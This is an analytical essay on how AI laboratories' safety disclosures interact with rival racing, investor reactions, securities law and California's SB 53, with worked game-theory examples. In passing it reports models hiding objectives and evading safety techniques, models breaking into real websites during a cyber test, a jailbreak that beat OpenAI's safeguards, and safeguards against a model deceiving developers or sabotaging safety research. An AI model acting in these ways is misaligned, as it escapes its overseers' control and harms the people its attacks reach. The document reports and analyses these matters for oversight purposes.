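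Being able to prove a claim doesn't guarantee that a firm will disclose it either, if a rival will also see the disclosure. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates a model that Wagenhofer published in 1990. A firm can prove its value to investors, who will then pay more for its shares, but a rival will attack if it believes the firm is valuable enough. Full disclosure is always one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Under some conditions there is another, in which the firm hides both bad news and good news that wouldn't raise its share price enough to make up for an attack.

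For example, suppose that all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the rival attacks any firm it believes is worth 70 or more, and an attack costs the firm 50. In one equilibrium, firms stay silent if they are worth less than 40 or between 70 and 90. The average silent firm is then worth 40, so investors pay 40 for it and the rival doesn't attack. A firm worth 85 would be left with 35 if it revealed its value, so it stays silent and is valued at 40. A firm worth 95 would keep 45 after an attack, so it reveals its value. If the firms worth less than 40 revealed their values, the rival would infer that any silent firm was worth more than 70 and would attack it.

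Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing and finds that even a small cost rules out full disclosure. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, show that actions can also be uninformative. They analyse a firm whose choice of financing is visible to both investors and a competitor. In many cases, strong and weak firms make the same choice in every reasonable equilibrium, so neither audience learns anything from it.

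### A warning that a competitor can hear

In Wagenhofer's model, a firm discloses information to look valuable. A laboratory that issues a safety warning may instead want to get defenders to fix a problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) builds a model of two competing AI laboratories around the benefit of such fixes.

One of two competing laboratories has run a safety evaluation and may have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability (the hazard). It also knows whether its own research has reached an advanced milestone, which would still leave its competitor a chance to catch up. If it publishes a warning, defenders act, and an accident that would hurt both laboratories becomes less likely. The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not reveal whether the laboratory has reached the milestone.

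The competitor then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up, for instance by starting a training run earlier. Proof of a hazard makes speeding up look riskier. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning is also evidence that the other laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable.

Ding illustrates the model with invented numbers. A fifth of evaluations find a hazard. Of the laboratories that find one, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. Accelerating is worth 10 to the competitor if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. It costs 3, plus another 3 once the hazard is confirmed. After a warning, acceleration therefore pays only if the probability that the other laboratory is advanced, multiplied by 10, is at least 6. This gives the belief threshold, u, of 0.6. In general,

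u = (cost of accelerating + extra cost from the hazard − gain if not advanced) ÷ (gain if advanced − gain if not advanced).

If the competitor saw a randomly chosen dangerous finding, it would put the probability at 70 percent and accelerate. But laboratories choose whether to warn, and an advanced laboratory loses 3 if the competitor accelerates, while any other laboratory loses 1. Each laboratory adds its expected loss from acceleration to the cost of preparing the warning, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. It warns if the total is less than the value of the defensive repairs plus any outside reward.

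Take a return of 4. If the competitor never accelerated, advanced and other laboratories would report equally often, a warning would imply a 70 percent chance of an advanced sender, and the competitor would want to accelerate after all. If it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would report only when preparation cost less than 1, while the others would report whenever it cost less than 3. Only about 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to make acceleration worthwhile. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at the probability of acceleration x that leaves the competitor indifferent:

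0.7(4 − 3x) ÷ [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6

The solution is x = 0.6061, so a warning triggers pursuit 60.61 percent of the time. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18.18 percent of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28.28 percent of the others. Given the same evidence of danger, a laboratory whose preparation cost is 3 would warn the public if it was not advanced but stay silent if it was.

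Before any news, the competitor would see a 22 percent chance that the other laboratory is advanced. A voluntary warning would raise this to 60 percent, and the same finding in a compulsory report would raise it to 70 percent. So a rational reader should treat a voluntary warning as proof of the hazard and as good evidence that the laboratory is advanced, though slightly weaker evidence than a compulsory report of the same finding.

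If a laboratory issues no warning, the reader's estimate falls only slightly, to about 20 percent. Grossman's reasoning about unlabelled boxes of apples fails here because the seller always knows how many apples are in the box, whereas a silent laboratory may have found nothing.

### Why rewards bring more warnings and more pursuit

In Ding's model, a subsidy for reporting dangerous findings that laboratories might otherwise withhold produces more warnings, but it also makes the competitor more likely to accelerate after each one.

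A higher return from warning leads some otherwise silent laboratories to issue warnings, with a larger proportional increase among advanced laboratories. If the competitor did not react, a warning would become a stronger sign of progress, and the competitor would then benefit from accelerating every time. As it accelerates more often, some advanced laboratories stop issuing warnings, until a warning once more implies a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced. In this range, doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that the competitor accelerates after each one, so the total amount of acceleration quadruples. Once the return reaches 6.6, the competitor accelerates after every warning.

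| | Return of 2.475 | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 11.25% | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 17.50% | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60.00% | 60.00% | 60.87% |
| Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | 37.50% | 60.61% | 100% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0394 | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

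An official who checked only the published warnings could easily miss this, because there would be more of them, they would still be accurate, and they would come from much the same mix of laboratories as before.

The 60 percent figure stays exactly constant only under the simplifying assumption that the competitor's cost of accelerating is known. When Ding lets that cost vary, a subsidy slightly raises the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories, but warnings and pursuit still rise together.

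Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model, even though they provoke some pursuit. The laboratory would suffer in the accident too, so it has no incentive to issue a warning that makes one more likely. In the example, its return without a reward is only 0.75, pursuit follows about 11 percent of warnings, and the accident probability falls by 0.0202 percentage points. With a return that low, there is also an equilibrium in which fear of pursuit keeps every laboratory silent, though Ding gives technical reasons for setting it aside. A modest reward increases the benefit, which peaks at a return of 2.475. Above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good.

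This is relevant to the charge that the Mythos warning was an advertisement, because Ding counts publicity as an outside reward. If a laboratory benefits from the publicity, readers can no longer conclude from its willingness to warn that the warning made an accident less likely. The same is true if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

### Adding a confidential channel

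Ding then lets the laboratory choose between a public warning and a confidential report, which defenders can see but the competitor cannot. The confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for the public warning.

An advanced laboratory will go public only if the extra 0.25 it gains by doing so is at least as large as its expected loss from pursuit. Pursuit lowers its payoff by 3, so the chance of pursuit can't exceed 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33 percent. If the competitor pursued more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were not advanced, and the competitor would have no reason to pursue them.

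The confidential channel therefore cuts pursuit after a public warning from 60.61 percent to 8.33 percent. It also leads laboratories to report more of their findings. Advanced laboratories now report 31.25 percent of theirs, about a third of those in confidence. Other laboratories report 32.64 percent, all in public. The reduction in accident probability grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points.

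This large improvement depends on Ding's assumption that a confidential report earns the same outside reward as a public one, which is 3.25 of the total return of 4. A government payment could work that way, but publicity requires a public report. If the outside reward were all publicity, a confidential report would be worth only 0.5. Under Ding's conditions, nobody would then use the confidential channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.61 percent. A confidential option is therefore least useful for a laboratory that mainly wants attention. The calculation also assumes that the channel never leaks.

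### Where real warnings depart from the model

In the model, every warning comes with proof. Anthropic's April announcement included proof for some claims, such as the flaw in OpenBSD, but not for others, such as the thousands of flaws it could not yet describe. The analysis by Farrell and Gibbons fits the unproven claims better, because a laboratory that had found much less could have made the same claims and received the same publicity. Readers therefore have to consider what the laboratory would lose by exaggerating, which could be a good deal if the owners of the software later count the flaws and publish the total.

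Real warnings also tend to come with performance data. Ding distinguishes the model from the Mythos case because Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress. The effect of such data depends on whether the laboratory would have published it anyway. Suppose, with a return of 4, that a laboratory has to reveal its progress only if it issues a warning. The competitor would then always chase an advanced laboratory, and only 8.33 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding would report it. If the laboratory instead publishes its scores anyway to attract customers, the competitor already knows the laboratory's progress, and a warning brings no additional pursuit. Advanced laboratories would then report as often as the others, 33.33 percent of the time. Withholding warnings for competitive reasons is therefore a bigger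 worry for unannounced models than for products whose scores a company already advertises.

The model also depends on how competitors react to being behind. Ding points to OpenAI's own account of its work on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. The company began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a laboratory speeding up after news of a rival's progress, but the news was not a safety warning. The evidence from the Mythos episode is weaker. OpenAI expanded its programme of cyber access for trusted users soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme dated from February, and public records are not enough to establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Wider access for defenders also isn't the kind of acceleration the model describes.

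*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some experimental support for Ding's assumption that a competitor who seems to be behind will take more risk to catch up. In the experiment's two-player game, risky moves speed up a player's progress but build up that player's own risk. The experiment doesn't show how much a competitor would infer from a warning.

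If the leader is too far ahead to catch, the logic reverses. News of its progress would discourage the competitor, so advanced laboratories would have a reason to disclose it. But Amodei says the American companies are close together, so Ding's assumption that competitors can still contest the lead is more plausible for them.

### What other readers can infer

The 60 percent estimate is the correct probability given who chooses to report. An investor, regulator or customer with the same information should therefore reach the same figure as the competitor. But their reactions can change which laboratories choose to report.

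When investors are the main audience, stronger companies may be more willing to disclose information. *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts* (Zhou, 2025) describes joint research on companies that voluntarily forecast their next earnings. Managers who expected good long-term results were more likely to issue a forecast. Investors become suspicious if a company later stops forecasting, and this is a greater risk for companies with poor prospects. The decision to forecast predicted performance for up to three years, even after the researchers accounted for current results. The relationship was weaker in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter, as one would expect if managers also worry about what potential competitors learn from a forecast.

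An AI company that sells shares faces both pressures. In Ding's example, if investors gave advanced laboratories an extra reward of 2 for warning, advanced and other laboratories would report equally often. A warning would then imply a 70 percent chance that the sender is advanced, and the competitor would accelerate every time. So when a company depends heavily on investors' good opinion, they have less reason to discount the progress its warning implies.

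Regulators care most about the hazard itself, and a verified warning establishes that it exists, whatever the laboratory's motives. Silence is much less informative. In the example, 20 percent of all laboratories have a dangerous finding, as do about 16 percent of those that issue no public warning. Regulators who penalise laboratories for reporting will receive fewer reports. If the threat of official action lowered the return to reporting from 4 to 2, laboratories of both kinds would report half as often. Compulsory public reports would remove the selection problem, but the competitor would then accelerate after every dangerous finding. Ding suggests comparing voluntary warnings with confidential, compulsory evaluation records held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator, which would show what laboratories had left out. This comparison could still mislead if the rules changed which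 tests companies chose to run.

Customers learn the least from this kind of inference, because research progress is a poor guide to reliability. They would learn more from a warranty like the one Grossman describes, where the seller pays if the product fails.

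## How investors have responded to reports of danger

If investors treat danger as a sign of commercial strength, an AI developer's shares should rise when it warns about its own model. Anthropic's shares did not trade until November 19, 2026, so the earlier evidence comes from security software companies. Their shares fell after three pieces of news from Anthropic.

### Three falls in security shares

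On February 20, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that finds vulnerabilities in code and helps developers repair them. Shares in CrowdStrike fell about 8 percent that day. Anthropic had not called the tool too dangerous to release, so investors were not responding to a warning.

The second fall followed the leak of the draft about Claude Mythos. Fortune first reported the leak on Thursday, March 26. Sharecast News (2026) reported that by 11:15 the next morning in New York, CrowdStrike was down 5.4 percent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5, Zscaler 5.6, Netskope 6.3 and Tenable 8.3.

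Security shares fell again after the official announcement on April 7. This drop is harder to interpret because investors learned at the same time that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would get early access to the model.

Analysts disagreed about what the sellers feared. The investment bank Stephens thought the sellers had misunderstood the leak. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Stephens took the model's "cyber capabilities" to mean its potential for misuse in attacks. Stephens did not expect the model to replace security products, and called AI a "cyber threat accelerant" that would make protection more important, which implies that security shares should have risen.

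Berenberg, another bank, did see Anthropic as a competitor to security companies, but a minor one. It estimated that the kind of work Claude Code Security does makes up about 1.2 percent of the security market. If a company with a typical mix of products lost all of that business, its sales would fall by about 1.2 percent, yet Palo Alto's shares fell by more than four times as much. Either investors expected Anthropic to move into other kinds of security, or something else pushed the shares down. Berenberg thought the news was bad for companies that manage vulnerabilities, such as Tenable, and Tenable did fall the most. Its fall is the best evidence in the March figures that competition affected share prices, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one company on one morning.

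The shares may also have been falling anyway. Kumaresan notes that CrowdStrike had already lost 21 percent since the start of the year.

These explanations predict different winners and losers, so prices outside the security industry would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Shares that should fall most | Shares that should hold up better |
|---|---|---|
| A new competitor | Companies that sell vulnerability scanning | Firewall makers, and companies outside security |
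| Greater cyber risk | Likely victims of attacks, and cyber insurers | Security companies, which could sell more protection |
| A falling market | Software companies in general, whether or not they sell security | Companies whose shares usually move less than the market |

### What a proper event study would need

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a price change came from a piece of news. They first measure how a share normally moves with the market, usually over several months before the event. The unexplained part of the change on the day is the abnormal return:

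abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that the market fell 1.5 percent on the day of the leak, and that CrowdStrike's α was zero and its β was 1.2. The market would account for 1.8 percentage points of the 5.4-point fall, leaving 3.6. If software shares had done worse than the market that day, comparing CrowdStrike with other software companies might remove another 2 points. The remaining 1.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance if the share often moved 2 or 3 points for reasons unrelated to the market or the sector.

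The researchers would also have to treat the security companies as a group, because their shares tend to move together. Five share prices falling on the same morning are closer to one observation than to five. Closing prices would be better than prices from 11:15, and prices over the following days would show whether buyers came back.

Choosing the events is just as important. People remember the three events because prices fell. A fair sample would include every comparable announcement from every developer, whether or not prices moved. One example is OpenAI's conclusion on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level.

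Even a clean finding that security companies' shares fell wouldn't show whether investors were reacting to the danger or the product, because attackers and defenders want the same hacking skill. Biology results would separate the two better, because few legitimate customers want help making a known biological weapon. If investors valued danger itself, or the publicity it brings, an AI developer's shares should also rise after an alarming biology result.

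### Did the warning raise Anthropic's valuation?

The timing of Anthropic's Mythos warning may look suspicious because the company's valuation rose afterward. In February, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. It issued the warning on April 7. In May, investors put in another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for the public offering in November.

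Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation in the spring, more than tripling while the valuation rose about two and a half times. The company gave its annual revenue rate as about $14 billion in February, and Particle News reports a rate of roughly $47 billion in early May. Investors paid about $27 for each dollar of annual revenue before the warning and about $21 after it.

The ratio of valuation to revenue had hardly changed by the time of the offering. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which put its valuation at about $22 per dollar of annual revenue.

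Sales growth is enough to explain the higher valuations, but the warning may still have had an effect. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, so the ratio of valuation to revenue might have fallen further without Mythos. The publicity may also have brought in customers for other Claude models. Very little of the $47 billion can have come from Mythos itself, because Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations and was giving them free credits.

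Investors did respond to ordinary business news. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 45 percent in three months, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls disappointing by the company's standards. The company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because people already knew Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period compared with OpenAI's.

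Some observers treated danger as a business risk. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats news of AI models going rogue as a real issue for investors.

### Anthropic's shares after the safety delay

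Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on June 1. It published the document on October 26 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50, peaked at $114.99 and were trading at about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

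This made a direct test possible, and one came quickly. When Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, the shares opened about 7 percent higher. The rise is very weak evidence that investors reward a company for warning about its own technology, although it looks like the strongest yet.

Nolan reports that, over the preceding weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Monday's opening was investors' first chance to trade on Nasdaq after both the rumours and the delay, so we can't separate their effects on the opening price. Some experts thought the rumours were overblown. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Investors who took the rumours seriously on Monday may have been paying for a dangerous capability. That would support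 the original claim, but they would have been responding to the rumoured breakthrough, not the delay.

The shares had also traded for only six days, far too few to establish how they normally move. On the first day, they fell about 17 percent from their peak by mid-afternoon. The rise was also very large for the news that supposedly caused it. Seven percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation is about $105 billion, more than six times Anthropic's revenue for a quarter. Investors would have had to conclude a great deal from a six-week delay, for example that the next model was far stronger than they had thought or that new regulation would protect the company's lead.

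Other AI developers' share prices don't yet offer a cleaner test of how investors respond to reports of danger. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, but its shares also reflect its rocket business. Google's AI work is likewise only part of a much larger company. OpenAI, then valued by investors at $852 billion, filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to list and said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

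### The prospectus beside the risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14 and a 335-page prospectus for investors ten weeks later. Nearly a third of the prospectus describes risks.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the main warnings in the prospectus. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) goes through the August arguments claim by claim.

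| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Current models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment |
| Loss of control | Misaligned models could undermine safety research or end up "operating outside of our intended controls" | Eight specific routes to disaster, with arguments that current models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities |
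| Measuring alignment | Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline" | A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines alignment tests only in part |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Outside the three kinds of risk assessed |
| Cyberattacks | People could misuse models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure | Not one of the main threats assessed |

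The documents seem to contradict each other on catastrophic risk because they cover different periods. In August, Anthropic was assessing the models it had on July 15, while in a prospectus it has to warn people who may hold the shares for years. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise describes the risk from current models as low but puts the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

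The difference on measurement is more troubling, because the risk report relies heavily on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. It argues that seriously misaligned models would probably have given themselves away. Yet Anthropic tells investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline. If that happens, the argument for a "low" rating gets weaker even if the models don't get worse. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had already failed to notice real incidents. Its models broke into real websites three times during a cyber evaluation, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

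Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the danger. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" but higher than for earlier models. By August, Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links this change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also became less confident in its rating for automated AI research. According to Webull, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

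The risk report describes specific failures as well as general dangers. Anthropic admitted that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the document. An investor judging how well Anthropic manages its risks could learn more from that admission than from many pages about possible dangers.

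The risk report also contained commercial news. Anthropic revealed an unreleased system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

### Does the prospectus play the danger down?

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety, and reads the prospectus to mean that the company would let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run.

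The main reply is that the risk factors section of a prospectus, which lists what could go wrong, follows a legal form. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Under SEC rules, a company must explain how each risk affects the company itself or the shares on offer. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that harms to workers or the public therefore appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. Extinction fits badly into such a list because, as The State of AI observes, the whole legal framework is built on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

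The prospectus's legal form explains a good deal, including the dry tone and the attention to insurance. But it pushes companies towards listing too many dangers, since they can lose a lawsuit over a risk they left out and rarely suffer for including one. The form didn't require Anthropic to be brief about existential risk in a document of 240,000 words, or prevent the company from stating how likely its own experts think a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz is probably right about the emphasis. The stronger accusation, that Anthropic hid the danger from investors, doesn't fit the prospectus, in which the company warns of risks to humanity and says that people within it share the concern.

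### What securities law requires

US law gives investors several ways to challenge such statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact. They can also sue if it omitted an important fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign the document, and they can also be liable. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

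Damages under Section 11 are based on the price a buyer paid, but any amount above the offer price does not count. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because of something it had wrongly left out, a buyer who paid the offer price of $83 could claim $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could claim no more than that. While the shares trade above $83, buyers can generally recover nothing under Section 11, however misleading a statement may have been.

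Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud, covers a wider range of statements and can apply to a blog post, an interview or a system card. Investors have to show that they relied on the statement and that the speaker misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer that publishes no hacking score is therefore in a safer position than one that publishes only the score measured with safeguards on and lets investors think it describes the model without them.

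A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told courts to weigh both the event's probability and the size of its effect. A small chance of a catastrophic accident can therefore be material, though the test gives odd results for human extinction, because the loss would be enormous but no shareholders would survive to sue.

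Warnings can also mislead investors. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over risk warnings that described a privacy failure only as a possibility when the company had allegedly already discovered one. An AI company whose alignment tests have already become less reliable therefore takes a risk if its prospectus says only that they "may" become less reliable. Anthropic's wording is partly protected because the company also says that its models have already become better at getting around some safety techniques.

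Ratings such as "low" are opinions, which gives a company partial legal protection. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an honestly held opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine the basis for it. Congress created a safe harbour for predictions that come with proper warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Courts may still consider specific warnings, so a detailed list of risks has some legal value.

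The SEC has also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had overstated how well its AI took orders without human help. None of these companies had called its product dangerous, but saying that a model can break into almost anything is also a claim about what the product can do. A developer that exaggerated such a danger while selling shares could therefore face the same accusation.

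Honest warnings also carry legal risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A shareholder's lawyer could compare Hubinger's estimate with the prospectus and ask why the company gave investors no figure. Anthropic could answer that the estimate was one employee's opinion about future systems. It would find it harder to explain a test result that its safety staff considered alarming but its prospectus described as routine.

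## How thresholds turn results into obligations

Securities law can punish a company for misdescribing a test result to its shareholders. A capability threshold goes further by obliging the company to act on the result. The developer usually defines the dangerous level of ability, chooses the tests and pass marks that stand in for it, and decides whether a particular model has reached it. State law in the US mostly requires the developer to keep its own promises, so its obligations depend heavily on how it worded them.

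### How GPT-5.3-Codex became "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Under the company's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

No single test measures that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past attacks that caused severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and then matched each skill with a test.

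| Skill | Test | What counts | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional-level hacking puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | Same as its successor | No change |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench: 34 real flaws in web applications, with no description of the flaw | Success rate on single attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Running a whole attack | Cyber Range: 15 simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

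GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests leave out so much. For example, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have weaker defences and fewer distractions than real ones. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High, so it treated the model as High.

Some outside evidence supported a lower rating. The model solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security firm Irregular. On three other groups of tasks, it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, although Irregular ran the two with different supporting software. OpenAI could have cited these results to keep the model below the threshold and avoid the extra work.

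The High label committed OpenAI to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

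OpenAI also decides which safeguards are sufficient. Testers at the British AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that got prohibited answers to 78 percent of a set of test requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the safeguards adequate anyway, partly because anyone who used such a jailbreak would still face monitoring and could lose their account. That may be right, but it means the company had a lot of discretion even after the model had crossed the threshold.

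Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In a blog post the same day, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Anyone who read only Altman's post would have mistaken a precautionary rating for a finding about what the model could do. A month later, OpenAI applied High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

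### What California's law adds

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A California law requires the companies it covers to publish a framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the threshold requirement to the bill, but legislators did not say where the thresholds should be.

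Under SB 53, a score has legal force only because of what the developer has promised. If a developer's framework requires certain safeguards for High models, and the developer classifies a model as High, releasing it without them may break the law. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

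SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not cover a failure to follow the framework. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them with California's.

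### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's framework required any model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. According to the group, OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place.

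OpenAI had anticipated the argument in a system card note, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

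OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of what it is doing after an hour is less likely to escape a company's control than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI had no good way to tell which kind of model it had. It admits in the same system card that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

OpenAI also reported evidence pointing the other way. It described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the Cyber Range results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis and 50 million tokens. Both observations make it harder to rule out that the model could run a long operation without human help, though neither proves it.

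OpenAI therefore applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it could not measure it well. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards would have been compulsory even under its own reading of the framework.

If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had the required safeguards. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The dispute was therefore about whether the duty applied.

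Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the framework did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued, more practically, that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. That argument is hard to rebut, because SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it. OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence in January and faced nothing worse than criticism.

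### What the authorities did

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known. So nobody with authority has ruled on whether a developer can rely on its own reading of an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and they might treat a published framework the same way even though it isn't a contract.

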